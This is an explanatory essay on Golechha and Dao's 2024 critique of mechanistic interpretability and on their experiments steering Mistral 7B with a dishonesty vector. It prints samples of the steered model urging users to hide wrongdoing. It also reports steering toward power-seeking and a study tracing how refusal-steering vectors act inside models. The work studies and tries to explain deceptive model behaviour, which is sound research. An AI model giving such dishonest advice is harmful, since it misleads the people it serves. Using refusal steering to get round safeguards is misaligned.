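# Golechha and Dao's 2024 critique of mechanistic interpretability and their case for studying representations

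## Interpretability research by early 2024 and the authors' complaint

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers compare this to reverse engineering because they start with the very large set of numbers that makes up a trained network and try to recover the procedure it carries out. By early 2024 they had done this in detail for a handful of small tasks. In *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, Golechha and Dao (2024) objected that most of this work studied convenient cases in which the whole behavior showed up in a single predicted word, whereas a behavior like dishonesty unfolds over an entire answer. They proposed that researchers instead study representations, which are patterns in a model's internal activations that stand for a property of the input or of the coming output.

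### How a language model arrives at a word

The models in question are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

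Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the unembedding, the logit of a token t is

logit(t) = Σ ⟨o_c, u_t⟩,

where o_c is what component c added to the stream and u_t is the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to t. Direct logit attribution means looking at these terms one at a time. If the next word should be "Mary" and one attention head has a large positive term for "Mary", that head pushed directly toward the right answer.

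A component can also act indirectly, by changing what later components compute, and researchers usually detect this with activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, gives an example. A researcher runs the model on a text about the Colosseum in Rome and stores the activations, then runs it on a text about the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The researcher then repeats the Paris run, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Rome run. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried the location. Doing this for many components yields a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a given behavior.

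Single neurons turned out to be poor building blocks for such explanations, since one neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Many researchers therefore look for directions, vectors in activation space that each represent one concept. The dot product of an activation with an honesty direction, say, measures how much "honesty" the activation contains, and adding the direction to the activations should make the output more honest. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding many directions at once. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set,

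x ≈ Σ h_i f_i,

with a penalty during training that keeps most of the coefficients h_i at zero. In the ideal case an ambiguous cat-or-car activation comes apart into one direction for cats and another for cars.

### Circuits and directions

The best-known circuit performs indirect-object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. They built the prompts from 15 templates and filled the slots with random single-token names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across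 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Working backward from the logits, Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in the late layers that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Another group of heads stops the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and heads further upstream detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads. The explanation was incomplete even for this simple task. When they disabled the name movers, backup heads took over, and the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

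Other researchers traced how GPT-2 small performs greater-than, the task of completing a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Researchers also reverse-engineered a tiny transformer trained only on modular addition (clock arithmetic). Bereska and Gavves classify greater-than and indirect-object identification as narrow behaviors in a larger model, and modular addition as a toy case that permits a comprehensive analysis. In all three tasks, the answer is a single token at a known position.

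In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for high-level concepts in a network's overall activity instead of analysing its circuits. To find a direction for honesty, they gave a model true statements with instructions to be honest, then the same statements with instructions to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token and subtracted one set from the other. They called the direction along which these differences varied most the "reading vector". It distinguished honest from dishonest runs in unseen examples with over 90% accuracy. Adding it to the activations made a model tell the truth after a prompt to lie. When they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States.

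Their work on power-seeking applied the same idea with a different method, training small add-on weight matrices to shift the model's representations. They tested the altered models in text games that score how much power a player acquires. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 when they steered the model away from power-seeking and rose to 108.0 when they steered it toward power-seeking. The model steered away from power-seeking played about as well as the original, with a game reward of 19.4 compared with 19.5.

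*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of this line of work, divides the method into two steps, *reading* and *control*. Neither step explains which layers write the direction into the residual stream, which layers respond to it, or how a shift in the middle of the network turns into a lie a dozen words later. Zou and colleagues left such questions out on purpose, arguing by analogy that biology is not just applied chemistry, though they wanted both kinds of research to continue. Their own results show why the omission matters, since a direction can track a concept very well and still have little or no effect on what the model does. For the concept of utility (which of two situations is better), the direction with the highest reading accuracy came from logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's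 behavior little or not at all.

Golechha and Dao applied the tools of circuit research to the representations studied in representation engineering, and called for a mechanistic account of a direction. Their test case was a dishonesty direction in the model Mistral 7B, and they learned little about it from these tools.

### From one token to a whole answer

Golechha and Dao call a task token-aligned when its prompts share a fixed structure, so that the answer can be read off one predictable token. Circuit researchers rely on this property to measure performance with a single number, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", and to average activations across prompts. When Wang and colleagues disabled a head, they replaced its output with its average over other prompts. They had to compute those averages separately for each template, because a position that holds a verb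 in one template may hold a noun in another. This part of the argument still holds. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small partly because a single-token answer makes success easy to score.

Golechha and Dao give an example of a behavior that lacks this property. A user writes "I cheated on an exam", and the model's answer starts honestly but later becomes dishonest. A score based on the first token would count the answer as honest. Choosing a later token does not help, because other answers become dishonest at different words, and sometimes only the advice as a whole is dishonest.

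For free-form answers, this seems obviously right, but it is unclear how many of the behaviors that matter are like this. Golechha and Dao refer in their abstract to "most capabilities important for safety and trust", but they don't count them in the paper. A refusal to help with a harmful request, for example, usually shows in the first few words. Even their own material is milder than the exam example. Of the eight steered answers they print in an appendix, seven open with the word "No", followed by advice to keep quiet or otherwise act dishonestly.

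Zou and colleagues also describe an exam case, in which their model played a student who had received a D- and could get away with lying about it. The model answered "D-". At the token for the grade, however, it gave D a probability of only 39.8%, against 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A, so about 60% of the probability lay on better grades. Zou and colleagues read this as a leaning toward dishonesty that the output conceals. If they are right, the output text is a poor guide to the model's leanings, which supports looking inside the model. But the leaning showed up in the distribution over one token at one position, which is the kind of measurement that token-aligned research relies on.

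A researcher could narrow the exam question to one with a yes-or-no answer. Golechha and Dao reply that narrowing the prompts can change the behavior under study. If a model answers "no" when asked whether cheating is acceptable, that is evidence about its stated opinions, but perhaps very little about the advice it would give a worried student. They argue the point without measuring it. Zou and colleagues provide some support with their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 picked the true answer 29.9% of the time when Zou and colleagues scored it by the probability of each answer option, and 59.2% when they asked it to rate how truthful each option was. The change of format made almost no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model (31.0% and 32.2%), so Golechha and Dao are right to claim only that narrowing the prompts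 can change behavior.

The last part of the argument is a calculation. Without a designated token, the object of study becomes the whole answer, and for a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^N possible answers of length N. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000. One token therefore has 32,000 possible values, which a computer can score all at once, and two tokens already have about a billion combinations. For 20 tokens, roughly one sentence,

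32,000^20 = 3.2^20 × 10^80 ≈ 1.3 × 10^90.

Nobody can compute a metric over every string a model might generate. Golechha and Dao conclude that representations are the level at which such behaviors become tractable. They accordingly define a feature as a yes-or-no property of the input, such as whether it mentions an exam, and a behavior as a yes-or-no property of the whole generated answer, such as whether it is dishonest. If the model represents a behavior as a direction, one dot product at each position replaces a calculation over an astronomical number of possible sentences.

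The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Researchers never enumerate the possible inputs either, and those grow just as fast; Wang and colleagues drew a sample from 15 templates. Nearly all of the 10^90 strings are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability. One could sample a few hundred real answers and have people label them, or follow a single generated answer through the network, as later methods do. The calculation rules out only exhaustive study of outputs. Researchers still have to show empirically, for each behavior of interest, that a compact representation exists and that the model acts on it. The logistic-regression result on utility is a reason for caution about the second claim.

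### Borrowed criticism and the two versions

Golechha and Dao also suggest that the field had overstated its progress. They cite *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, for the charge that researchers cherry-pick their results. Bereska and Gavves, citing the same survey for this criticism, explain cherry-picking as relying on a few convincing examples or pictures without comprehensive evaluation.

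In their survey, Räuker and colleagues call the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and complain that papers too often treat hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a researcher who decides that a visualization of a neuron looks like a dog and declares the neuron a dog detector has not yet tested that claim. They add that experts have sometimes spent many hours explaining how a network performs a very simple task. But their criticism also covers image classifiers and methods unrelated to circuits, and they describe mechanistic interpretability itself as an ambitious and potentially very valuable goal. Golechha and Dao did not audit the circuit literature themselves, so their paper provides a citation for cherry-picking but no new evidence of it.

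They also doubt that circuit analysis will scale. The token-alignment argument supports doubt about extending it to broader behaviors rather than to larger models. Other researchers had already applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model much larger than GPT-2 small, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. That task is still token-aligned because the output is a single letter. Bereska and Gavves make a similar distinction when they report progress on narrow behaviors in bigger models but call the extension to broader behaviors challenging. Zou and colleagues went further and thought it unlikely that circuits could fully explain neural networks even in principle, partly because some networks keep working after entire layers are removed.

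Golechha and Dao comment only briefly on sparse autoencoders, and mostly favorably. They take the readable features that these autoencoders had found as support for their own position, because representations are worth studying if activations break down into directions that people can understand. They note that searching a model's activations for all its features is much harder than studying a small set chosen for one task, because networks pack more features into their activations than they have neurons. Their one reservation is that the research they cite on splitting activations into features used a plain type of MLP, while most of the recent open models, including Mistral, use SwiGLU, a variant with a more complicated nonlinearity. They ran no experiments on sparse autoencoders, and the evidence that later made many researchers more cautious about the method did not yet exist.

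Golechha and Dao posted the first version of the paper on February 6, 2024, as a position paper titled "Toward New Frameworks for Studying Model Representations". Some of its early experiments came out of MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The second version, from July 11, 2024, has the present title, which replaces "new frameworks" with the more modest "challenges". Its abstract also ties their complaint to capabilities that matter for safety and trust, which the February abstract did not emphasize. This makes the claim easier to defend, because critics can no longer answer it by pointing to harmless abilities that happen to fit in one token. Golechha and Dao still describe the July version as a position paper in its conclusion, and they still call for new frameworks without supplying one.

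The July version went to a one-day workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna on July 27, 2024. The workshop accepted 93 papers after double-blind review, but it was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication. The organizers had already acknowledged in their call for papers that critics fault the field for "cherry-picked, toy tasks". They asked for cases in which mechanistic methods beat strong alternatives, such as representation engineering, on a real problem in a fair comparison. One of the organizers was Neel Nanda, who had led the modular-addition work.

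## The dishonesty experiments on Mistral 7B

Golechha and Dao used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v1, the chat version of a 32-layer open model, as their test case. They first checked that adding a dishonesty direction made its answers dishonest, then tried to find out how.

### Extracting the direction

The method is the one that Zou and colleagues used for their reading vector. The researcher puts ordinary instructions and ready-made answers into an honest and a dishonest template, cuts each answer off after its first token, after its second, and so on to the end, and runs the model on every fragment under both templates. For an instruction q and an answer a_k, cut off after token k, this gives two activations at each layer:

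h⁺ = Rep(T⁺(q, a_k))[−1] and h⁻ = Rep(T⁻(q, a_k))[−1].

Here T⁺ and T⁻ are the honest and dishonest templates, Rep is the residual stream at that layer, and [−1] means the last token position.

The answer text is the same under both templates, so the difference h⁺ − h⁻ mostly reflects the instruction rather than the topic or wording. Zou and colleagues use every token of the answer because they expect honesty or dishonesty to be involved in generating each one.

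Golechha and Dao took the first principal component of these differences, the axis along which the differences vary most. Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference before this step. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean, which would remove most of the signal if all the differences pointed from dishonest to honest. Either end of the resulting axis could be the honest one, so the researcher has to work out which it is and take the opposite end as the dishonesty direction.

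This produced 32 vectors, one per layer. Neighboring layers had similar vectors, and the vectors from the last ten layers were all very similar to one another. Layer 15, which Golechha and Dao chose for steering, comes well before those ten, so the vector they studied most closely is probably rather different from the dishonesty direction just before the model picks a word.

### Twenty requests for advice

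To steer the model, Golechha and Dao added the layer-15 dishonesty vector d to the residual stream at every token position, replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. They had ChatGPT write 20 questions asking how to respond to a situation. In one, the user has taken credit for a colleague's work and wonders whether to admit it to the boss. The normal model recommended admitting it, while the steered model recommended keeping it secret and suggested that the user "delete this question from your history". Golechha and Dao counted the steered answers as dishonest on all 20 questions.

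Twenty out of 20 is a strong result for a single vector in a single layer, but the sample is small. A true success rate of 86% would produce a perfect score about one time in 20, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. Golechha and Dao also don't report independent ratings of the answers or a comparison with a random vector of the same length. Some of the answers they print are odd rather than dishonest. The model generated advice to throw the money away for a user who had found some on the street, and it responded to a user who had betrayed a secret with "I don't have any powers."

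The paper's other headline figure, an accuracy of 95.05%, comes from a different model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and a method by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. The method takes the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements, and the resulting direction separated true from false statements in unseen data. Golechha and Dao used it to illustrate how one might evaluate a feature, by how well its direction splits the inputs. They evaluate a behavior by how well adding the direction changes the output. They did not report a classification accuracy for the dishonesty vector in Mistral.

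For most of the 20 questions, Golechha and Dao showed that the vector makes the model recommend dishonesty, but not that it makes the model lie. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes, so a dishonest output is one that contradicts the model's own belief. Most of the questions ask for advice about owning up to something, and "No, you should not tell your parents" is advice to conceal a wrong, which a model could give sincerely. Some steered answers do include claims that probably contradict information the model has, such as that the duty to report found money to the police is a "common myth", and one question concerns a plain fact about Paris.

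Even if the unsteered answer reveals the model's belief, a steered answer that reverses it may not be dishonest, because steering may have changed the belief as well as the report. Golechha and Dao didn't check whether it did. The same problem affects research on detecting lies. *Did you lie* (2026) argues that a fair test needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and that most existing test models don't meet this requirement.

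The vector may also have produced part of the result by promoting negative answers. Of the 20 steered answers, 16 begin with "No". Most of the questions have the form "Should I admit it?", to which the honest advice is yes, so a vector that only promoted negative answers would often produce dishonest advice. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) gives this explanation some support. Levy used the method of Zou and colleagues to build a lie detector on a compressed copy of the same Mistral model. It detected lies that the model told on request, but it also responded to negation. When Levy forced the model to answer "Do you like dogs?", the detector triggered for "No" but not for "Yes". It also triggered on fiction and on correct arithmetic about an invented currency, "qubiots", but not on the same sum in dollars. Levy concluded that it might be detecting anything other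 than the retrieval of facts.

Levy extracted the directions from different data and combined them across layers, and how well a direction works as a detector does not determine its effect when added to the activations. The steered answers also include reasons for secrecy and warnings about getting caught, not just a "No". Still, the confound would have been easy to remove by rewording some questions so that the dishonest answer is yes, as in "Should I hide this from my boss?"

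Later steering experiments used a better test, the MASK benchmark, which separates honesty from knowledge. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread the steering across layers and improved honesty on MASK in six of seven models, compared with both no steering and single-layer steering. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* (2026), one honesty direction raised the MASK score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 53.6% to 81.2%. These results make it more plausible that such directions can affect honesty itself, but the experiments used other vectors and mostly other models.

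Zou and colleagues also distinguish manipulation, where a researcher adds or suppresses some activity and observes the effect, from termination, where the researcher removes the activity to see whether the behavior depends on it. Golechha and Dao used only manipulation. They traced what happens to a vector they inserted themselves, which doesn't show whether Mistral uses the same direction when it is dishonest unprompted.

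### From the vector to words

Golechha and Dao rejected the simplest explanation of steering, that the vector directly raises the scores of dishonest-sounding words. They tested it by multiplying the layer-15 vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final activation, and converting the scores into probabilities. The top ten tokens were "Fake" (0.0073), "secret" (0.0069), "ango", "rub", "Fine", "convenient", "perfectly", "completely", "exagger" and "Rub" (0.0022). Golechha and Dao called the top tokens seemingly arbitrary and noted that the distribution was spread out.

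The word "arbitrary" is hard to accept, because "fake" and "secret" are about as close to dishonesty as single words get, and "exagger" is the beginning of "exaggerate". The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a uniform distribution would give each one a probability of about 0.00003. The probability of "fake" was about 230 times that.

The probabilities depend on the length of the vector. A token's probability is proportional to exp(s⟨d, u_t⟩), where d is the direction, u_t is the token's part of the unembedding matrix, and s scales the vector. Changing s can make the probabilities for any direction nearly uniform or concentrated on a few tokens. The ranking doesn't depend on s, and it has two or three relevant words at or near the top, but relevant words are easy to find after seeing the list. A comparison with the top tokens of random directions would have been more convincing than either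 reading.

Golechha and Dao found a similar mixture of top tokens in other layers, including "fake", "myth" and "nonsense", but also "sky", "moon", "grass", "birds" and "trees", which they considered unrelated to dishonesty. These words may be more related to it than they look, since stock examples of falsehoods include a green sky and a moon made of cheese, but this is a guess.

Their conclusion may still be right, though for a reason they don't give. Most of the steered answers begin with "No", yet "No" is not among the top ten words. If the vector worked only by raising word scores directly, the answers would probably be full of "fake" and "secret". Later layers apparently turn the vector into a word that suits the question.

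A second simple explanation is that steering matters only at the start. The vector might change "Yes" to "No", and the model would then continue consistently with "No" without further steering. Golechha and Dao compared the log probability of each token in the steered answers with and without steering. Some later tokens also showed large differences, and in the text they conclude that the model needs steering throughout the answer. In a figure caption, they write more cautiously that it needs steering only at a fraction of the positions.

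The caption is closer to the evidence. Where the difference is small, the normal model gives the next dishonest word about the same probability as the steered model does, given the dishonest words before it. At those positions, the earlier words are enough to keep the answer dishonest, as the rejected explanation predicts. Even a large difference at the thirtieth token, for example, would not show that the model needs steering there, because the two runs also differ at every earlier position, and attention heads carry the effects of earlier steering forward. Golechha and Dao did not report a direct test, which would be to steer for the first few tokens, stop, and see whether the answer turns honest.

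### Direct logit attribution

To find which parts of the model produce the steering effect, Golechha and Dao split the residual stream into the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and measured how much each raised the scores of dishonest tokens at several steering strengths. Blocks before layer 15 showed no change because they run before the injection. Many blocks after it contributed, and MLPs contributed much more than attention. The MLP in layer 30, the second-to-last layer counting from zero, pushed toward honesty. Golechha and Dao concluded that steering does not act through a sparse circuit and that its direct effects are spread over many blocks.

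The figure for this analysis shows one example. Golechha and Dao write that most of the contributing blocks were the same across several examples and that the layer-30 result recurred, but they give no averages.

A more basic problem concerns the method, and Dao already knew about it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, a paper with Dao as one of its four equal authors, had shown that attribution can mislead when later components erase what earlier ones wrote. Direct logit attribution treats each output as if it reached the end of the network intact. In a small 4-layer transformer, Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of one early attention head's output b remained in the residual stream a at later points, using the ratio

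a·b / ‖b‖².

The ratio rose to about 1 when the early head wrote its output and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer were writing roughly the negative of the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues removed the early head's output from the input to those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that they were responding to that output.

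Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which attribution gives the wrong answer. When a sentence about something in a cupboard ends with "either on the top or on the", the small model correctly predicts "bottom". Attribution credited the early head with favoring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. Across random training text, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average. They recommended testing varied prompts and adding activation patching.

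Golechha and Dao did add patching, but they neither cite this result nor test for erasure. If the MLP in layer 30 cancels part of what earlier MLPs wrote, its push toward honesty and their large push toward dishonesty are partly the same quantity with opposite signs, and the net effect may involve fewer blocks than the figure suggests. Their finding that attention blocks contribute negatively to the dishonesty directions of later layers is also consistent with erasure by attention heads. However, erasure in Mistral is only a hypothesis, because Janiak and colleagues studied one head in a tiny model.

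Golechha and Dao offer a mathematical reason for the difference between attention and MLPs. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the positions it attends to, with weights w_j that add up to 1. If the same vector d is added at every position j, and leaving aside normalization, the head's output becomes

Σ w_j W(x_j + d) = Σ w_j W x_j + W d,

where W is the head's fixed matrix. The extra term W d is the same whatever the text says. An MLP in Mistral instead computes

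W_out(W_in r ∗ SiLU(W_gate r)),

where r is its input, ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a nonlinear function. When r becomes r + d, the text and the steering vector multiply each other, and nobody can separate their effects by simple addition. This makes MLPs a natural place for a general push toward dishonesty to become a particular word.

The argument is less complete for attention than Golechha and Dao suggest. Steering also changes the weights w_j, as they acknowledge, so a head may start copying from different words, and which words it copies from depends on the text. The formula is also exact only for the first attention block after the injection, because after that block the change in the residual stream is no longer the same at every position.

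### Patching and the KL recovery score

Activation patching normally requires two prompts that match position by position, which open-ended questions do not provide. Golechha and Dao avoided this problem by running the same prompt twice, once with a steering vector that made the model dishonest (the "clean" run) and once normally (the "corrupted" run). They then copied activations from the steered run into the normal run and measured how much of the dishonest behavior this reproduced. This is probably the most reusable idea in their experiments, since it works for any behavior that a steering vector can produce.

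For the measurement, they used KL divergence, which compares a probability distribution Q with a reference distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero when the two are identical. Their score is

recovery = 1 − D(clean‖patched) / D(clean‖corrupted).

A patch scores 0 if it does nothing, 1 if it fully reproduces the steered distribution, and below 0 if it moves the model further from that distribution.

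Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" and "Yes" are the only possible tokens. The steered model gives "No" a probability of 80%, the normal model 10%, and the normal model with one patched component 20%. Then

D(clean‖corrupted) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36,

D(clean‖patched) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83,

and recovery is 1 − 0.83/1.36 ≈ 0.39. The patch covered only a seventh of the distance from 10% to 80%, yet it scores 39%, so a recovery score is not the share of dishonesty restored.

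Golechha and Dao chose this score because it covers the whole distribution over tokens instead of only the top one, but they say they are "still unsure if this is principled". Their doubt is reasonable, because steering may also change the model's tone or fluency, and a patch that restores those changes also improves the score. The score also compares distributions over a single next token, although Golechha and Dao mainly criticized earlier research for relying on single tokens. Since 16 of the 20 answers began with "No", the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would have been a simple check on most of their examples.

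When Golechha and Dao patched attention heads one at a time, they found that many heads each contributed a little. They took this as another difficulty for circuit analysis, which works best when a few heads account for most of the effect. In the caption to a figure averaging over the 20 questions, however, they write that "very few heads" are consistently important. Both can be true if many heads matter a little on each question but different heads matter on different questions. That would differ from finding a single dense circuit, and some of the variation might be noise.

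This design should also be expected to produce small effects from single patches. In the steered run, the vector is in the residual stream at every position, and all later components respond to it. A single patch copies one component's response into a run without the vector, where everything else behaves normally. A random vector of the same length might produce an equally diffuse pattern, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the diffuseness comes from dishonesty. Later circuit studies of steering returned to this question.

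Patching one component at a time also misses components that duplicate one another, as the backup heads did in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Golechha and Dao therefore patched two at a time, using only whole attention and MLP blocks to save computing time. Mistral's 64 blocks form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Averaged over the 20 questions, patching a pair of blocks recovered more than the sum of their separate effects.

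The score probably did not create this result. In the invented example, the patch changed the odds of "No" from 1:9 to 1:4, multiplying them by 2.25. A second, independent patch of the same strength would raise the probability to 36% and recovery to about 70%, which is less than twice 39%. In this two-token case, the combined effect of independent patches is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so a combined effect larger than the sum suggests that the components work together. Other patterns are possible with a full vocabulary, but the pair result is still the paper's best evidence that patching components one at a time misses something.

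In these pairs, layer 16 had the largest joint effect with many other layers, a pattern that single patches had not revealed. But the vector was injected at layer 15, so layer 16 is the first full layer to process it and can pass its response on to every later layer. Its prominence may reflect where Golechha and Dao injected the vector more than where Mistral handles dishonesty. Injecting at layer 10 or layer 20 would help test this, because if the injection point explains the result, the prominent layer should move with it.

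## The research they called for and how steering is now explained

Golechha and Dao close their experiments with two questions they could not answer: how and why a model forms representations, and how these representations affect a long answer. They suggest several directions for research, most in a sentence or two, but none is a method that someone could apply. Researchers have since made a good deal of progress on the second question and some on the first.

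### The proposals

Golechha and Dao first propose defining features better. If any yes-or-no property of the input is a feature, then having an odd number of letters is as much a feature as mentioning an exam. They acknowledge this, and they don't think restricting the definition to "human-interpretable" properties helps, because nobody has defined that term well either. They suggest comparing how often a feature occurs in real data with how often it occurs in random Gaussian noise, presumably so that a property common in data and absent from noise counts as important. But this measures the data rather than the model, and a given model may not use a property even if it is very informative about text. They also suggest using information theory to identify features and causality to arrange them in hierarchies, but they don't give a formula for either.

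*Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a more developed framework for causality. Its basic test, the interchange intervention, is activation patching used to check a specific prediction. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model stores whether the user has already confessed. Copying that value from another conversation should then change the model's advice in the way the researcher predicted. This gives a fairly precise meaning to the claim that a model uses a variable, but the researcher still has to guess which variable to look for.

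Golechha and Dao also want to treat a model as a map from features to behaviors. A researcher might then explain that a request for advice about a hidden wrong leads to an answer that recommends secrecy, without describing every component in between. They hope such explanations would carry over between models, since the features and behaviors correspond to human concepts rather than to the parts of one network. However, the map may not be simple, since even twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations. This is a good reason to follow another of their proposals and study a small set of features and behaviors chosen for one task, although the researcher may leave out one that matters.

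Later evidence supports distinguishing features from behaviors. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from different source texts in three models, searching each time for the best layer and strength. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting a behavior, before any answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors from answers that already showed the behavior succeeded only about 20% of the time. For example, a model's representation of emoji-filled text apparently works poorly for making it write such text, and its state just before writing works better. Golechha and Dao's dishonesty vector is probably closer to the vectors taken before an answer, because it mostly reflects the instruction and what the model is about to write, not the words already in the answer.

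Their last two proposals concern how a model's components read and alter representations, and how representations emerge as a model trains.

### Prompts of different lengths

Tracing components was difficult in 2024 partly because circuit methods needed prompts that line up token by token. Automatic methods could avoid this requirement by summing a connection's effects over all positions, but Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that this distorts the result. Strong positive and negative effects at different words can cancel, making an important connection seem unimportant. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, summing changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of the data changed about 4%.

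Their solution is a schema that divides each prompt into labeled spans. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both get the label "Subject", even though one is a single word and the other is two. The method then combines the effects within each span. A language model can write the schemas and apply them. The resulting circuits needed far fewer connections to match the full model's answers than circuits that ignore position did, and automatic schemas worked about as well as those written by people.

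This relaxes the alignment requirement for prompts but not for answers. All three of their tasks still end in a single token, and the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. A user's question about cheating followed by a paragraph of advice has no fixed order of spans.

### Following a steering vector through an answer

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) extended circuit analysis to whole answers for one behavior, refusing requests. They used vectors that push a model toward or away from refusing and examined which connections carry the effect. Like Golechha and Dao, they compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text.

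They first had the steered model generate an answer. At each position i in that answer, they gave the steered and the unsteered model the same text up to that point and compared the tokens that the two would choose next. Their score is

m = logit(y_i) − logit(y_i*),

where y_i is the steered model's choice and y_i* is the unsteered model's choice. They skipped positions where the two agreed. Circuit research normally needs a pair of tokens that the researcher picks in advance, like "Mary" and "John". Here the two runs supply a new pair wherever they disagree, and following one generated answer avoids the V^N possible ones.

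A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimated each edge's effect from gradients while raising the steering strength in ten steps. They averaged the estimates over positions and answers and assembled the important edges into a circuit. Then they tested the circuit by steering the model while holding all other edges at their unsteered values. The measure is

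faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where C is the circuit, M is the fully steered model and ∅ is the unsteered model. A circuit that carries none of the steering effect scores 0, and one that carries all of it scores 1. These are the circuits that reached 0.85:

| Model | Edges from the steering layer onward | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10.2% |
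| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8.2% |

The edges outside the circuit recovered almost nothing, and random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. Cheng and colleagues also obtained refusal vectors in three ways for two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others.

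An attention head decides how much to read from each earlier position and copies information from there. The next experiments tested these two jobs separately. For each new token, Cheng and colleagues ran the unsteered model on the text so far, saved its attention scores and forced the steered model to use them. The success rate of steering fell by only 8.83 percentage points on average. When they froze the copied information (the attention values) instead, the success rate fell by 64 points. The frozen scores came from a model reading the steered text, so attention could still change in response to words already in the answer. But steering hardly depends on the vector itself redirecting attention, at least for refusal. The 2024 formula for attention had not settled whether it did.

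The same formula contains the term W d, the steering vector multiplied by a head's fixed matrix. Golechha and Dao concluded that attention's only direct effect on the output was to push arbitrary tokens. Cheng and colleagues calculated a version of this term for individual heads and decoded it into word scores. One of their vectors for Gemma, decoded directly, gave tokens like "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". Multiplied by one head's matrix, it gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and by another's, "integrity" and "honesty". So decoding a vector directly, as Golechha and Dao did at layer 15, can miss what later components extract from it.

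Cheng and colleagues selected these words from each head's top 20, which makes relevant ones easier to find. Steering success fell by 47 points when they removed the terms, which is better evidence that the terms matter. It fell by 45 points when they removed the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, so MLPs seem about as important. This fits the emphasis Golechha and Dao put on MLPs, but Cheng and colleagues didn't study in detail what the MLPs do.

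### Sparse or diffuse effects

Cheng and colleagues' circuit, which has a tenth of the edges, is hard to compare with Golechha and Dao's 2024 conclusion that steering does not act through a sparse circuit, although the two results seem to conflict. Golechha and Dao studied dishonesty in one model, patched one or two components at a time, and compared probability distributions over the next token. Cheng and colleagues studied refusal in three other models, tested thousands of edges together, and used logit differences throughout the answer.

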